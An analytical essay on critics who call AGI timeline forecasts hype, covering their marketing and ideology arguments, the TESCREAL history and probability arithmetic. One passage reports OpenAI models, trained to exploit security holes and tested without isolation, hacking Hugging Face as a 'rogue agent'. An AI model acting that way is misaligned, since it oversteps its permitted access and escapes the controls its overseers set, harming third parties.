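# Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres on AGI timelines as hype

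## Who the critics are and what they claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. A timeline is a forecast of when such a system will arrive, usually given as a year or as the probability that it will arrive by a certain year. The heads of several AI companies, and many researchers outside them, expect AGI within a few years. A small group of scholars regards these forecasts as hype, meaning inflated claims about a technology that benefit the people who sell or fund it. The best known are the linguist Emily M. Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. Their main texts are *The TESCREAL bundle*, a paper by Gebru and Torres in *First Monday* (April 2024), and *The AI Con*, a book by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna (May 2025).

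### AGI, language models and timelines

The current argument about timelines is mostly about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the word that actually followed and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that later predictions are slightly better. Given the words "the capital of France is", the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Companies also train the model further to follow instructions, and many now connect it to tools such as a web browser.

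After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many published forecasts of AGI's arrival moved earlier. Some forecasters also discuss superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than any human at nearly everything, and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Bender and Hanna call people who expect abundance from such machines "boosters" and people who expect catastrophe "doomers", and they think both camps feed the same hype.

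Two people who both predict "AGI by 2030" may mean quite different things, because the definition of AGI is not settled. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, collected several differing definitions. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that he has no one-sentence definition. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. A very good advertising system might meet that last definition without being able to do a chemist's job, and a more capable system might not meet it if its makers gave it away.

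### The authors

Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and according to TIME she does not consider herself an AI researcher. She starts from the difference between the form of language and its meaning. In a 2020 paper she and a co-author imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and listens to two people talk. Eventually it predicts their replies well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of them. The impersonation fails when the other islander needs help fending off a bear, because the octopus has never understood what the words mean. Bender worries about the islander, who trusts whatever is sending the replies.

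Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI research team until 2020, when, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), the company fired her over a paper on the costs and biases of large language models. Google maintains that she resigned. In 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which does AI research outside the large companies. She also co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that works to bring more Black people into the field. In September 2026 she received a Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize often called the "alternative Nobel". Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honours her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", among other things. She has finished a book, part memoir and part manifesto, also titled *Deep Unlearning*, which Simon & Schuster is due to publish in the United States on February 16, 2027.

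Torres used to belong to the movements they now attack. For about the first decade of their career they identified as a transhumanist (someone who wants technology to carry people beyond their biological limits), an effective altruist (part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and a longtermist (someone who gives great moral weight to the very far future). They wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, and by their own account the institute pushed them out and took down their articles after they turned against its outlook. Torres therefore knows the literature at first hand, but also has a quarrel with the people who wrote it. They have at times taken the danger from advanced AI seriously, and in August 2022 published an essay in the *Washington Post* headlined "How AI could accidentally extinguish mankind".

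Hanna is director of research at DAIR. According to *The AI Con*, her book with Bender, she was previously a senior research scientist on Google's Ethical AI team, which Gebru had helped to lead. She studies the labour that goes into the data behind AI systems.

The critics are close colleagues. Hanna works at the institute Gebru founded, Bender and Gebru have written together, and Hanna and Bender recommend the TESCREAL paper to their readers. Gebru endorses Bender and Hanna's book, *The AI Con*, in *Reviews* on the book's website. In *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an excerpt from the book, Bender and Hanna (2025) describe the AI industry as a small world whose researchers and founders circulate among a few firms. The critics also form a small world, so their agreement does not amount to four independent findings.

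### A short chronology

- March 2021: Bender, Gebru and colleagues publish *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A "stochastic parrot" is a language model that strings together word forms by probability without reference to meaning.
- August 2022: Bender and Hanna begin streaming *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, in which they react to examples of hype. It becomes a podcast the next spring, and they told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, that it supplied much of the book's material.
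- March 31, 2023: The *Stochastic Parrots* authors publish a joint statement on an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, an entry in Bender, in *Media*, her own list of publications and interviews.
- 2023: Gebru and Torres coin the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that, in their view, drive the pursuit of AGI.
- April 2024: *First Monday* publishes their paper.
- May 2025: *The AI Con* appears.
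- May 4, 2026: Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, criticise a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted.
- October 1 and November 5, 2026: Gebru restates the case in two long interviews, one with the news programme *Democracy Now!* and one with the journalist Gil Duran.

### Three claims that need separating

"AGI timelines are hype" can mean at least three things, and these authors often assert all of them in the same breath.

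The marketing claim is that short timelines help companies sell products, raise money and get the regulation they want. Gebru said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that AI executives are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent".

Gebru and Torres argue at length in the TESCREAL paper that people expect AGI soon because of their ideology, a set of beliefs about humanity's destiny that already includes AGI.

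The critics argue that nobody has good grounds for predicting that AGI will arrive soon. Hanna and Bender write that AGI "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology". In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview in Scientific American's July 2026 issue, Gebru calls her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and says that researchers neglect basic practices such as keeping test questions out of the training data. If she is right, some of the scores that forecasters rely on are weaker evidence than they appear.

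A forecast can be marketing, ideology or a claim without good evidence, and each of these charges can hold without the other two. Suppose a roofer warns homeowners of a great storm on Friday because he wants to sell repairs. He has no special beliefs about storms, and satellite pictures show the storm on its way, so his warning is marketing but also well founded. Now suppose the warning comes from a retired woman who has nothing to sell and expects the storm because her church teaches that one is near. The satellite pictures are the same, so only the charge of ideology holds. Finally, suppose a man with no business and no creed predicts a storm under a clear sky because he misread his barometer. In his case, only the charge of poor evidence holds.

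A homeowner who can't read satellite pictures has good reason to discount a roofer's storm warning if he is her only source. But discounting it gives her no reason to think a storm less likely than she did before he warned her. Similarly, proof that a chief executive profits from a short AGI timeline is a reason to look for better sources, but it isn't direct evidence about when AGI will come.

If the evidence for short timelines really is poor, the marketing and ideology claims could reasonably explain why so many well-informed people still believe in them. But someone first has to show that the belief is an error. The critics' case therefore depends mostly on their claim about the evidence, although much of their best-known writing is about marketing and ideology.

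The marketing and ideology claims are slightly in tension, because one describes people who promote AGI without believing in it and the other describes people who would promote it even if they gained nothing. Bender and Hanna address this by dividing investors into two groups. They suggest that many venture capitalists may just be "following fashion", while others are "true believers" with money to spare. That is plausible, but it means that evidence about one group doesn't carry over to the other, and a company may well employ both kinds of people.

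Much of these critics' work does not depend on any of the three claims. Biased systems, badly paid data workers and the energy use of data centres are problems however far away AGI is. *New Scientist*'s reviewer, quoted in *The AI Con*'s collection of reviews, found many of the book's arguments about social harm correct regardless of how powerful one thinks the systems are.

### Why they offer no date of their own

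Most sceptics about short timelines think AGI will come later than the companies expect. One of them is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, written in early 2025, he agrees that AGI can reasonably be defined as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can, but he sees "almost zero chance" of it arriving within two to three years. He and the people he disagrees with are answering the same question, and it will be clear who was right by early 2028 at the latest.

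Some people who are building the technology also give longer forecasts, so a distant date is not evidence that a person doubts the project. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, now heads a company that aims to build superintelligence. He has said that more basic research is needed and that AI that learns like a human and then surpasses humans is "five to twenty" years away. The essay *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q how will AGI be built* quotes this range and criticizes him for giving no engineering reasons for it.

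Neither Bender nor Gebru seems to have named a year for AGI's arrival. They usually reject the question. Hanna and Bender say that the term AGI "lacks a precise meaning". Bender told Gulan (2026) that leaders who promise an AI revolution without defining "AI" are making "empty and meaningless statements". In a talk reported in The Stanford Daily's *Utopia for Whom?*, Gebru asked why anyone would try to build "some undefined system that kind of sounds like a god". On this view, asking when AGI will arrive is like asking when society will become perfect, and giving a date would only make the idea seem more credible than it is.

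This position is coherent, but the critics do not always keep to it. If "AGI" has no meaning, then neither does "AGI is not imminent", yet Hanna and Bender deny that any such technology is imminent. Gebru goes further, telling Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that "magical machine gods don't exist". Read charitably, they mean that nothing now in development will soon meet any of the proposed definitions. That is a forecast, even without a year attached, and events can count against it. Forecasters can also avoid the objection that the question is ill-formed by predicting something narrower than AGI, such as the year in which AI systems will do a programmer's whole job.

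When reporters ask Gebru how she knows that there are no machine gods, she replies that she is the wrong person to ask. She means that the burden of proof lies with the people making the extraordinary claim. That is a fair reply to people who offer no evidence. But forecasters who have published measurements and a method have accepted that burden, and critics have to say what is wrong with the measurements.

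## The case that AGI predictions are marketing

Bender and Hanna's complaint about "AGI" develops from an older one about the name "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy coined that name in a 1955 proposal, written with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, to fund a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a marketing term even in that first use. The four men wanted to study programming languages, artificial neurons and several other problems, and they needed one name for all of them that would appeal to a funder. They also wanted to distance the project from cybernetics, the related study of control and communication in machines. Bender and Hanna add that McCarthy had personal reasons for keeping out Norbert Wiener, the pioneer of cybernetics.

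Military and intelligence agencies paid for much of the early research, and funding rose and fell with the promises. The United States cut back sharply after a critical report in 1966, and Britain did the same after another in 1973. Both reports described great enthusiasm and lacklustre results. Bender and Hanna see the same habits today, with venture capitalists now supplying much of the money. They report that venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning companies in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of all venture capital investment that quarter.

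This history is a fair reason to be wary of AI researchers who make big promises. The origin of the name is weaker evidence, because scientists write every grant proposal to attract money, including proposals for work that succeeds.

Bender's more useful point is that people now apply the name "AI" to separate programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, match photographs of faces and generate text. A buyer who hears one name for all of them may imagine a single flexible intelligence behind them, so a success in biology makes a chatbot look cleverer. Bender and Hanna suggest talking about "automation" instead and asking exactly what a given product automates. The advice is good, though it fits some products better than others. A Go program can't translate a letter, but one large language model can translate it, draft a reply and write a program to file it, so some of the impression of generality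 comes from the product rather than the name.

### What "AGI" does for the people who promise it

Hanna and Bender think "AGI" now inspires the awe that "AI" inspired before marketers overused it. The lack of an agreed definition helps the marketing, because a company can't miss a target it never defined. They write that existing definitions mostly suit "the economic arrangements" of the people trying to build AGI, or the mystique of a few fringe ideologies. OpenAI is their best example. The definition in its public charter sounds momentous but is very hard to check, while its leaked agreement with Microsoft uses a profit test that an accountant could check.

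Companies can raise money by promising AGI. On January 21, 2025, at a White House event announcing the Stargate data-centre project, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment firm SoftBank, said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow. Bender and Hanna define hype as talking up something that you must buy or invest in as early as possible, or else miss out. The predicted date therefore matters as much as the product, because investors have little reason to commit money now to a machine that might arrive in sixty years. In an interview with KQED, Hanna described the same pressure on people with much less money. She said that managers hear that competitors will leave them behind, and teachers hear that they are failing to prepare their students for the job market.

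Hanna and Bender also think promises of AGI help hold off regulation. They point to a ten-year ban on state AI rules that the House of Representatives passed in 2025 as part of a funding bill. The Senate removed the ban that July, which weakens the example.

Their third charge is that people use the promise of AGI to excuse harm in the present. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said that people shouldn't worry about the emissions from AI systems because AGI will solve climate change. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to "crash wages" but also to make goods so cheap that this won't matter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested giving everyone a share of computing power, which he calls "universal basic compute". In each case the compensation for harm done now depends on a machine that doesn't exist yet, so the emissions and lost wages will remain if it comes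 late.

Son's remark is a very clear example of a timeline used in a sales pitch. Most of the other examples show only that a belief in AGI is convenient for the people who express it. That is enough for Bender and Hanna's argument, because they are not accusing everyone of lying. They write that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, but "what really matters is that they can sell it that way". On this version of the claim, a sincere executive is still doing marketing.

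### Why they count warnings as advertising

Companies do not usually tell customers that their product might kill everyone. Bender and Hanna argue that AI companies do so because a machine able to destroy humanity must be extremely powerful, and the companies are selling power. Boosters and doomers disagree about what AI will do to humanity, but both believe that someone is about to build a machine of almost unlimited ability. Bender and Hanna reject that belief.

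Bender and Hanna's book opens with a Senate forum in late 2023, at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone present for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna regard such numbers as fantasy presented as mathematics, and they think people who give them flatter themselves as heroes out to save humanity. As an example of the harm that the question overlooked, they give the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in January 2020 after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a video of a theft.

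A spread from 0 to 90% is a sign that the people in the room had no shared method, but it doesn't show that the right answer is 0%, which would also be a forecast.

The critics had made the argument months earlier, in their reply to the pause letter of March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Torres once wrote for, published the letter, and more than 2,000 people soon signed it, including Elon Musk. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, according to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023).

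The letter calling for an AI pause cited the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, and the paper's authors objected within days. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real. But it said these were overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype", aphrase quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. It also said the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations", and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell, one of the authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, which counted Musk's foundation as a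 major donor. She also said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant.

The pause letter is odd as advertising, because it asked companies to stop work on their next product and many of the people who signed it had no product to sell. The critics can answer that a pause would have left GPT-4 on sale, with a new reputation as the last safe model before the dangerous ones. That is possible, but such an effect does little to explain why a computer science professor would sign the letter.

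The heads of AI companies are better targets for this criticism. In May 2023 several of them signed a statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. Goudarzi (2023) pointed out that AI isn't a natural disaster like a tsunami, and asked why people with such grave fears would keep releasing it. Executives usually answer that a less careful rival would build it anyway. Gebru sees that answer as the sales pitch. She told Duran that the "coded message" is that the machine god will bring utopia if the good guys control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. A government that accepts this has a reason to favour the company giving the warning.

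### The argument in 2026

By 2026, both the warnings about AI and the criticism of them had grown louder. Bender told the BBC that the companies' talk of danger was part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies want people to look away from "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation". In the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, technology leaders said that they are warning about a future that is coming anyway, and that safety is their priority now as well as later.

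In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained models at Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and on September 12 published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) recounts that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea. On September 29 Amodei, Musk and other executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House.

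Gebru thinks the warnings prepared the way for the signing. She told Democracy Now! that the companies were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws". She calls this regulatory capture, which normally means that an agency meant to protect the public serves the industry it regulates instead. In *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), she described the signing as a performance. She thinks the companies are really telling the government to keep powerful models away from their rivals and to spare the companies themselves regulatory obstacles.

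Executives raised the alarm and signed nonbinding rules a few weeks later, which fits her account. It also fits a more ordinary explanation, that an administration never keen on binding rules produced voluntary ones. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president on AI, has dismissed the warnings as hype that helps companies such as Anthropic raise money, according to a Twin Cities PBS broadcast. He, too, calls this regulatory capture. Gebru uses the phrase to argue for enforcing the law against AI companies, while Sacks uses it against companies that ask for more regulation. Because the same accusation can support opposite policies, a reader needs to know which rules a company wants before judging whether it is seeking regulatory capture.

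Her argument is strongest when applied to particular incidents. Asked by 澎湃新闻 about the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, she said that OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit security holes and then tested them without isolating the test environment from the internet, and that the models did what their training had prepared them to do. She said that describing this as a super-powerful AI on the loose turns a company's incompetence into proof of its product's strength. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told Democracy Now! that OpenAI's "rogue agent" was a "canary in the coal mine". Both can be right, because the hack required both OpenAI's failure to isolate the test environment and models able to exploit that failure. Blaming OpenAI for the failure doesn't make the models any less capable.

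In the same interview, Gebru discussed a report that an American military AI system had mistaken an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. The crew were preparing to intercept it when an officer noticed that an AI had written the intelligence report. Gebru blames the "machine god" story for persuading people that such systems belong in military decisions at all. The link between hype and harm here is direct and does not depend on how far away AGI is.

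Bender's account of the companies' stock market plans is less convincing. She told Duran on November 5 that OpenAI and Anthropic had talked more about danger because they were planning to list their shares, and that they were now using the danger as an excuse not to list. Two weeks later Anthropic listed. If alarm counts as marketing both when a company is about to list and when it postpones, her theory fits any decision about the listing. KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) reports a more careful comment she made on the day Anthropic listed. She feared that the new money would help the company steer officials towards hypothetical dangers, when they should be hearing from people whose bosses have replaced them with a machine or who live near a data centre.

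### People with nothing to sell

The marketing claim is least convincing as an explanation for warnings from people who gain little by making them. Gebru told Duran that in 2015 she asked Musk why he worried more about AI than about climate change, and he replied that climate change would not kill every single human. She takes the long record as a sign that the story never changes. It is one, but this exchange took place seven years before ChatGPT, which also means that the fear did not begin as publicity for today's chatbots. Musk already had money and ambitions in technology, so his views are weak evidence for either side. Warnings from academics are better evidence. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Democracy Now! that he and others had raised the alarm for many years and that hundreds of researchers signed public statements in 2023.

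Some people have also quit their jobs to say these things. On Twin Cities PBS, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar answered the charge of regulatory capture by pointing out that a researcher who had left his company had nothing obvious to gain from new regulations. A former employee may still own shares, and a dramatic resignation brings attention. But resigning also means giving up a salary at one of the world's richest start-ups, which makes advertising the company an unlikely motive.

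Gebru is not swayed when people leave AI companies. She told 澎湃新闻 that she gives no credit to anything that people coming out of these companies say. In her view, if they think models have begun to improve themselves, they should publish a paper with data and code so that other researchers can check it. That is a sensible standard for a technical claim, but it is a different objection from the claim that AGI predictions are marketing. People who no longer have anything to sell can still be mistaken, or can have picked up the beliefs of the company where they worked, as Gebru thinks many of them have. She needs her claim about ideology to explain their predictions, because they are no longer marketing a product.

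The charge that AGI predictions distract from present harms assumes that attention to future dangers comes at the expense of attention to present ones, and the quotations on either side can't settle whether it does. Several problems Bender lists would get worse if the forecasters were right. Faster progress would mean more data centres and more workers whose bosses think a machine can replace them, so a union preparing for that has good reason to care how soon it will happen.

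Samrat X and Sharma end up in what they call a fourth camp, which holds that the AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone. They rightly see no contradiction between the two claims.

### How far to discount an executive's word

Some simple arithmetic shows what a self-interested forecast is worth. The numbers are an illustration and do not estimate any real person's honesty.

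Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within five years. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, AGI arrives by then in 200. Now a chief executive announces "AGI soon". If there is a 90% chance of his saying this whether or not it is true, he says it in 180 of the 200 worlds where AGI is coming and in 720 of the 800 where it isn't. AGI arrives in 180 of those 900 worlds, which is still 20%, so the announcement gives her no reason to change her estimate.

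Suppose instead that he is slightly constrained by the facts, and would say it with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false. She then hears it in 180 worlds with AGI and 480 without, so her estimate should rise from 20% to about 27% (180 of 660). She would learn more if he said nothing. He would keep quiet in only 20 of the worlds with AGI and in 320 of those without, so her estimate should then fall to about 6%.

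Announcements from several executives are stronger evidence than one only to the extent that each executive responds to the facts on his own. Four independent announcements would raise her estimate to about 56%. But executives who compete for the same investors and read each other's posts aren't independent. If the other three would have echoed the first whatever the facts were, her estimate should stay at 27%.

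The executive's announcement doesn't push the estimate below 20% in any of these cases. It would do so only if he were more likely to promise AGI when it isn't coming than when it is, perhaps because his products have disappointed and he has nothing else to sell. With the probabilities reversed, at 0.6 when AGI is coming and 0.9 when it isn't, the announcement would lower her estimate to about 14%. Gebru hints at something like this when she says that the companies talk about superintelligence "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". To make this an argument about timelines, she would have to show that companies promise more when their technology is doing worse.

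Without that, the reader can ignore the executive's forecast but can't treat it as evidence against AGI. She needs evidence from other sources to judge whether her 20% is too high or too low.

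## The case that AGI predictions come from an ideology

Some people who predict that AGI is near gain nothing by saying so. In *The TESCREAL bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace many of these predictions to a family of movements whose members expected such machines long before anyone could sell one. Their argument moves from an engineering problem to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human race by controlling who has children.

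### A machine with no defined job

Engineers test a bridge for a known load, and drug companies test a drug for a named illness at a stated dose. The testers know what would count as failure because each product has a defined purpose. AGI has no such purpose, because its makers want it to do any task in any circumstances, so Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design a proper safety test for it. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, quotes them as calling today's attempts at general systems "unscoped and thus unsafe".

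One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers and solve maths problems, among other things. Users soon got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online digest of the paper. Another example is Lesan AI, a start-up that makes translation software for Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer said that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, although those companies' models did badly in Ethiopian languages. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols".

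This is a good argument against selling a model for every purpose without testing it for any. It is less convincing against general systems themselves, because a buyer can choose a specific use and test for that. A hospital that wants a language model to draft discharge letters can test it on that task, using the hospital's own list of dangerous mistakes, even though the model has other uses. But nobody can test for unforeseen uses, and a model sold to the general public will have many of them.

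The argument doesn't show that AGI is far off. A machine could be nearly finished and still be impossible to test, which would be a reason for alarm.

### Seven movements and one acronym

If AGI is so hard to define and to test, why do people with billions to spend pursue it? Gebru and Torres looked for the answer in the writings of leading figures, in investigative reporting on organisations and their money, and in scholarship on the history of eugenics and transhumanism. They found seven overlapping ideologies, including the three that Torres once held:

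- Transhumanists want to re-engineer human bodies and minds until people become "posthuman".
- Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement. They were libertarians who thought that intelligence, order and vitality could grow without limit, given technology and free markets.
- Singularitarians expect a "Singularity", when AI begins to improve itself and change becomes too fast for people to comprehend.
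- Cosmists, in the modern sense, want our posthuman descendants to spread through space and re-engineer the universe itself.
- Rationalists, in this context, are the community around the blog LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. They try to reason better by studying probability and common biases, and many of them have concluded that AI is among the world's most important problems.
- Effective altruists rely on evidence and calculation to choose their good works. They began with global poverty, and many now work on AI.
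- Longtermists put so much weight on the far future because vastly more people could live then than live now.

The acronym began as a way to save space. In a 2023 Truthdig conversation, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said the draft had become unmanageable because the same people kept turning up in several movements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement and anticipated the Singularity. He was close to a leading Cosmist and to the rationalists, his Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he helped found longtermism. Gebru said she and Torres could never get to their point because they first had to remind the reader of these connections.

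Hardly anyone calls themselves a "TESCREAList". Marc Andreessen did for a while in his Twitter profile, as Torres (2023) noted in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*.

### From Julian Huxley to Anthropic

Transhumanism links eugenics to AI. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for a programme of encouraging the "fit" to have children and preventing the "unfit" from doing so. Eugenics led California to forcibly sterilise people from 1909 until 1979. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, writing that the human species could "transcend itself", and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Torres told the Truthdig audience that early transhumanists extended the eugenicists' goal, reasoning that if selective breeding could produce the best possible humans, people might as well go on to create something better than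 humans. Genetic engineering later offered a way to change people within one generation, and modern transhumanists present such changes as a personal choice.

Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988, and both Bostrom and Yudkowsky were active Extropians in the 1990s. In 2000 Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which received more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel. In 2007 Ben Goertzel, who wanted to build "transhuman AGI" and later wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, edited the first book on AGI with Cassio Pennachin. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Torres told Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that Legg had received $100,000 from the Canadian Singularity Institute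 after finishing his doctoral thesis.

Gebru and Torres then name financial backers of the companies, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist whom a jury later convicted of fraud.

| Company | Founded | Early money from people and funders in the bundle |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Elon Musk, Thiel and Tallinn were among the first investors |
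| OpenAI | 2015 | Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion; Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, granted $30 million in 2017 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Most of the $704 million it raised within a year, including $500 million from Bankman-Fried's companies |

This is the best-documented part of the paper, and it is good evidence about how the companies began. Nobody could expect a quick profit from AGI in 2010, so the founders' beliefs are a natural explanation for why they started DeepMind. Those beliefs explain less about what happened later. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI grew to a reported $10 billion in 2023, and Microsoft could want a share of a popular product without believing in a posthuman future. Torres acknowledged to Sirius that both profit and TESCREAL beliefs drive the race.

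As evidence of discriminatory attitudes, Gebru and Torres cite 1996 messages on the Extropian mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by "intelligence". Torres also found an email that Bostrom wrote that year as a 23-year-old student and has since apologised for. A 2002 paper by Bostrom lists "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones, as an existential risk alongside nuclear war. The former effective altruist Carla Cremer said that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tried out a scoring system that would deduct points for an IQ of 100. According to Globaia, the system gave low value to people working on poverty or climate change and the highest value to those working on AI.

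These examples are a reason to worry about who decides what an "aligned" or "beneficial" machine should value. But they come from particular people and organisations, and Gebru and Torres themselves say that many who work on AGI don't hold such views and may never have heard of these movements.

### What the ideology has to do with dates

The paper is about why people want AGI and barely discusses when it will come. Globaia's digest gives two dates from it. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known Singularitarian, predicted in 2005 that the Singularity would arrive in 2045, and Yudkowsky once predicted it for 2025. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru remembered Yudkowsky's year as 2023, and Torres replied that Yudkowsky had made the prediction long ago and had since grown more anxious about the Singularity. Both 2023 and 2025 have passed without a Singularity. That counts against Yudkowsky as a forecaster,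 but his date and Kurzweil's are twenty years apart, which hardly suggests that the ideology implies a particular date.

Longtermism in particular gives its followers no reason to expect AGI soon. Torres often cites a calculation of Bostrom's that starts from a 1% chance that 10⁵² digital people will live in the future, which amounts to 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then save 10³⁰ lives on average, compared with the roughly eight billion people alive today. With numbers this large, AGI is worth worrying about whether it is ten years away or two hundred. Gebru heard the argument more than a decade ago from someone who had been to an effective altruism conference and who told her that even a tiny chance of a murderous superintelligence made preventing it the most important task in the world, because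 so many people would live in the future.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in *Asterisk* magazine, Ozy Brennan objects that hardly anyone who works on AI risk reasons like this in practice. People who worry about advanced AI mostly expect it soon, and would worry much less if they didn't. Brennan concludes that the disagreement with Torres is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

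People need longtermism to justify worrying about an AI disaster only if they think the disaster is very unlikely. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone alive means 800 million expected deaths, which is enough to alarm someone who gives no thought to future generations. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight people, and only someone who counts the trillions not yet born would devote their life to preventing it. A critic who wants to blame longtermism for the concern about AI therefore first has to show, with arguments about AI itself, that the probability is tiny.

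Transhumanist beliefs could affect predicted dates more directly. Torres told Sirius that early transhumanists thought they might live forever if the posthuman future came within their lifetimes. A man of sixty who hopes for that has a strong motive to believe AGI will arrive by the time he is eighty. This could well have influenced some optimistic forecasts, but Gebru and Torres don't show that it did. They don't, for example, compare the forecasts of transhumanists with those of other researchers.

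Hope alone doesn't explain the pessimists. By Torres's account, Yudkowsky grew up believing that he would live forever, but now thinks AGI is so close that he has to face his own death. The critics turn to religion to explain his view, because religious belief can include terror as well as hope.

### AGI as a religion of the end times

Gebru and Torres think the TESCREAL movements share an eschatology, a religious account of humanity's final fate, in which a "value-aligned" AGI, one with the same goals as its makers, brings paradise and a misaligned one brings doom. Gebru calls this "a secular religion" and adds that it suits billionaires, because it asks them to save humanity and lets them keep their money. Torres has described it as a new religion whose heaven "is something we create ourselves", and in 2025 was still writing about a "new-age religion" in Silicon Valley that treats humanity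 as a transitional species.

Scholars of religion noticed the resemblance before the current AI boom. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, has seen apocalyptic language about AI since the early 2000s and published a book on it in 2010. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?* he explains that in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses God promises a new world, and that believers need "a glorious new body" to live in it. Kurzweil has a similar hope that we will escape our frail bodies.

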